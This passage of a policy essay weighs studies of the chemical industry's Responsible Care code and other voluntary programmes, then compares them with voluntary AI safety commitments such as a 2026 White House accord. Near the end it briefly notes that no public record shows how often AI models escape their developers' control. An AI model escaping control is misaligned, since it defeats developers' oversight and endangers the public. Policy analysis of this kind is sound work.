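The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they put the cost of accidents in the American chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. In the published version, they estimated that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of an accident by about two thirds. The results probably differ because an explosion damages the company's own plant and attracts immediate attention, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. A code can work without sanctions when it asks companies to do something that largely pays for itself.

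Results for other voluntary programmes also vary. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial academic debate, in which some researchers find them quite effective and others useless or harmful.

### Who joins, and whether expulsion helps

King and Lenox also found that in 1990 the members of Responsible Care tended to be larger and better known than other chemical companies, and dirtier than others in the same line of business. A code that nobody polices can attract such companies because membership lets them look responsible without doing much. But many members had belonged to the trade association before it introduced the code, so they had not necessarily joined to hide poor performance. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies joined in large numbers later or that clean ones left.

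In *Industry self-regulation and adverse selection* (2003), Michael Lenox and the policy researcher Jennifer Nash compared who joined four trade-association programmes, including Responsible Care. They found that programmes without explicit sanctions tended to attract more polluting companies, and that a real threat of expulsion could prevent this. Four programmes are too few to isolate the effect of expulsion, since the industries differed in many other ways. The comparison also covers who joined, not whether members improved afterwards.

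Associations depend on their members' fees, and they also face a legal obstacle to punishing members. King and Lenox note that American competition law often restricts the penalties that companies can agree to impose on each other. Expulsion may also do a company little harm. In a National Academies chapter on trade-association codes, Nash points out that companies can enjoy many benefits of an association's lobbying without joining it. In Australia, expulsion from the disinformation code did not keep X out of the association.

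When a company signs may also be a clue to its intentions. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied American electric utilities in a government programme to reduce greenhouse gases. They found that companies that joined at the start were more likely to make real changes than later joiners, whose cooperation was more often only symbolic. The scores for the 2023 White House AI commitments followed a similar pattern. Inviting everyone earlier would not necessarily produce better conduct, because early signers may be the companies for which the promise costs less to keep.

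### Being watched and being threatened

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act to examine when facilities carry out a commitment to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.

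The second finding does not necessarily contradict the bargaining model, in which a stronger threat produces a stronger promise. The model mainly explains why a company signs, while Short and Toffel studied what happens afterwards. A company that signs under pressure may lose interest once the pressure eases, unless someone keeps checking. Segerson and Miceli also had in mind a different kind of threat, a law that might be passed, whereas Short and Toffel looked at how regulators enforced an existing law.

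The result is harder to interpret because regulators do not choose their targets at random. They are more likely to threaten a facility they distrust, and such a facility may be less likely to keep its word whether or not they threaten it. Short and Toffel took past compliance into account, but inspectors may have had other reasons for suspicion that are not recorded in any database.

Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do what they had promised. In a related study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but the evidence was strong only for facilities with clean records. Regulators also scrutinized self-policing facilities less. This is sensible for companies with good records but risky for the rest, because close scrutiny is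 one of the conditions under which companies tend to keep their promises.

Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement. Their conclusion fits the enforcement pyramid but emphasizes inspection more than the size of the sanction. Outsiders can do some of the monitoring. In Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, Short describes activists as "another source of surveillance". The Midas Project has monitored AI companies in this way, although it can read only what they publish.

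### The industry's reply and outside certification

By 2002 the chemical industry was answering its critics by pointing to reforms. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), industry representative Yosie told the Duke Chronicle that the association had replaced its old codes with a modernised management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification. He also said that a United Nations summit in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative. Lenox agreed that the industry was becoming cleaner, but attributed this mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

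From 2005, Responsible Care required every participant to obtain certification from an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of accidents in the industry. King and Lenox had recommended outside checks, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn only about programmes without them. The pollution studies use data that end in 1996 and 2001, before certification was required, so they cannot show that Responsible Care fails in its present form.

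In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes use outside pressure to discipline members and often rely on third parties to check compliance. He cites a federal government report that says his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. King has an obvious interest in that judgment, although his earlier criticism of the programme gives it some weight. An auditor who certifies that a company has a sound management system has not necessarily confirmed that the company pollutes less. The auditors that AI companies agreed to appoint by the end of 2026 could have the same problem if they examine procedures without testing what the models do.

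### A market with a handful of signatories

Six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, whereas the chemical studies covered more than a thousand. Some of the studies' findings apply more strongly to a small group. When few companies sign, each is more likely to know that its breach could bring down the agreement, as in the example of the three companies that share a target. Regulators and campaigners can also watch six companies more easily than a thousand.

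The closest precedent among the cases King and Lenox discuss is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's safety body. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It oversaw relatively few companies, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed it. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. But regulation also limited competition between nuclear companies, so a careful operator had less reason to fear losing business to a careless one. AI developers compete intensely, and Anthropic gave that as a reason for dropping its commitment to pause.

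Expulsion is less useful in a small group. Responsible Care had 160 member companies in 1996 and could have expelled one without losing much coverage. A code with seven signatories loses a large part of its coverage when one leaves, so its administrator has more reason to tolerate a breach.

The statistical methods are also hard to apply. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that in concentrated industries almost all companies tend to join a code at the same time, which leaves researchers without a comparison group. The scoring of the 2023 White House commitments also lacks one, because it covers only signatories. Even a reliable average would be of limited use for AI, because a single developer could cause most of the harm that a code is meant to prevent, whereas one bad performer in an industry of 1,500 companies hardly affects total pollution.

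Good information may be the hardest thing to reproduce. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because American law required factories to report their emissions, and they warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. No comparable public record exists of how often AI models escape their developers' control, and California needed a formal investigation to get a figure from OpenAI.

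Large companies can also change the odds that a law will pass, which are fixed in the bargaining model. If a law would cost a company $100 million, lobbying that lowers its chance of passing from 40 to 10 percent is worth up to $30 million. A small chemical maker would have little hope of changing the odds and might leave the lobbying to others. A handful of very large companies can afford to lobby, and each would keep a substantial share of the benefit.
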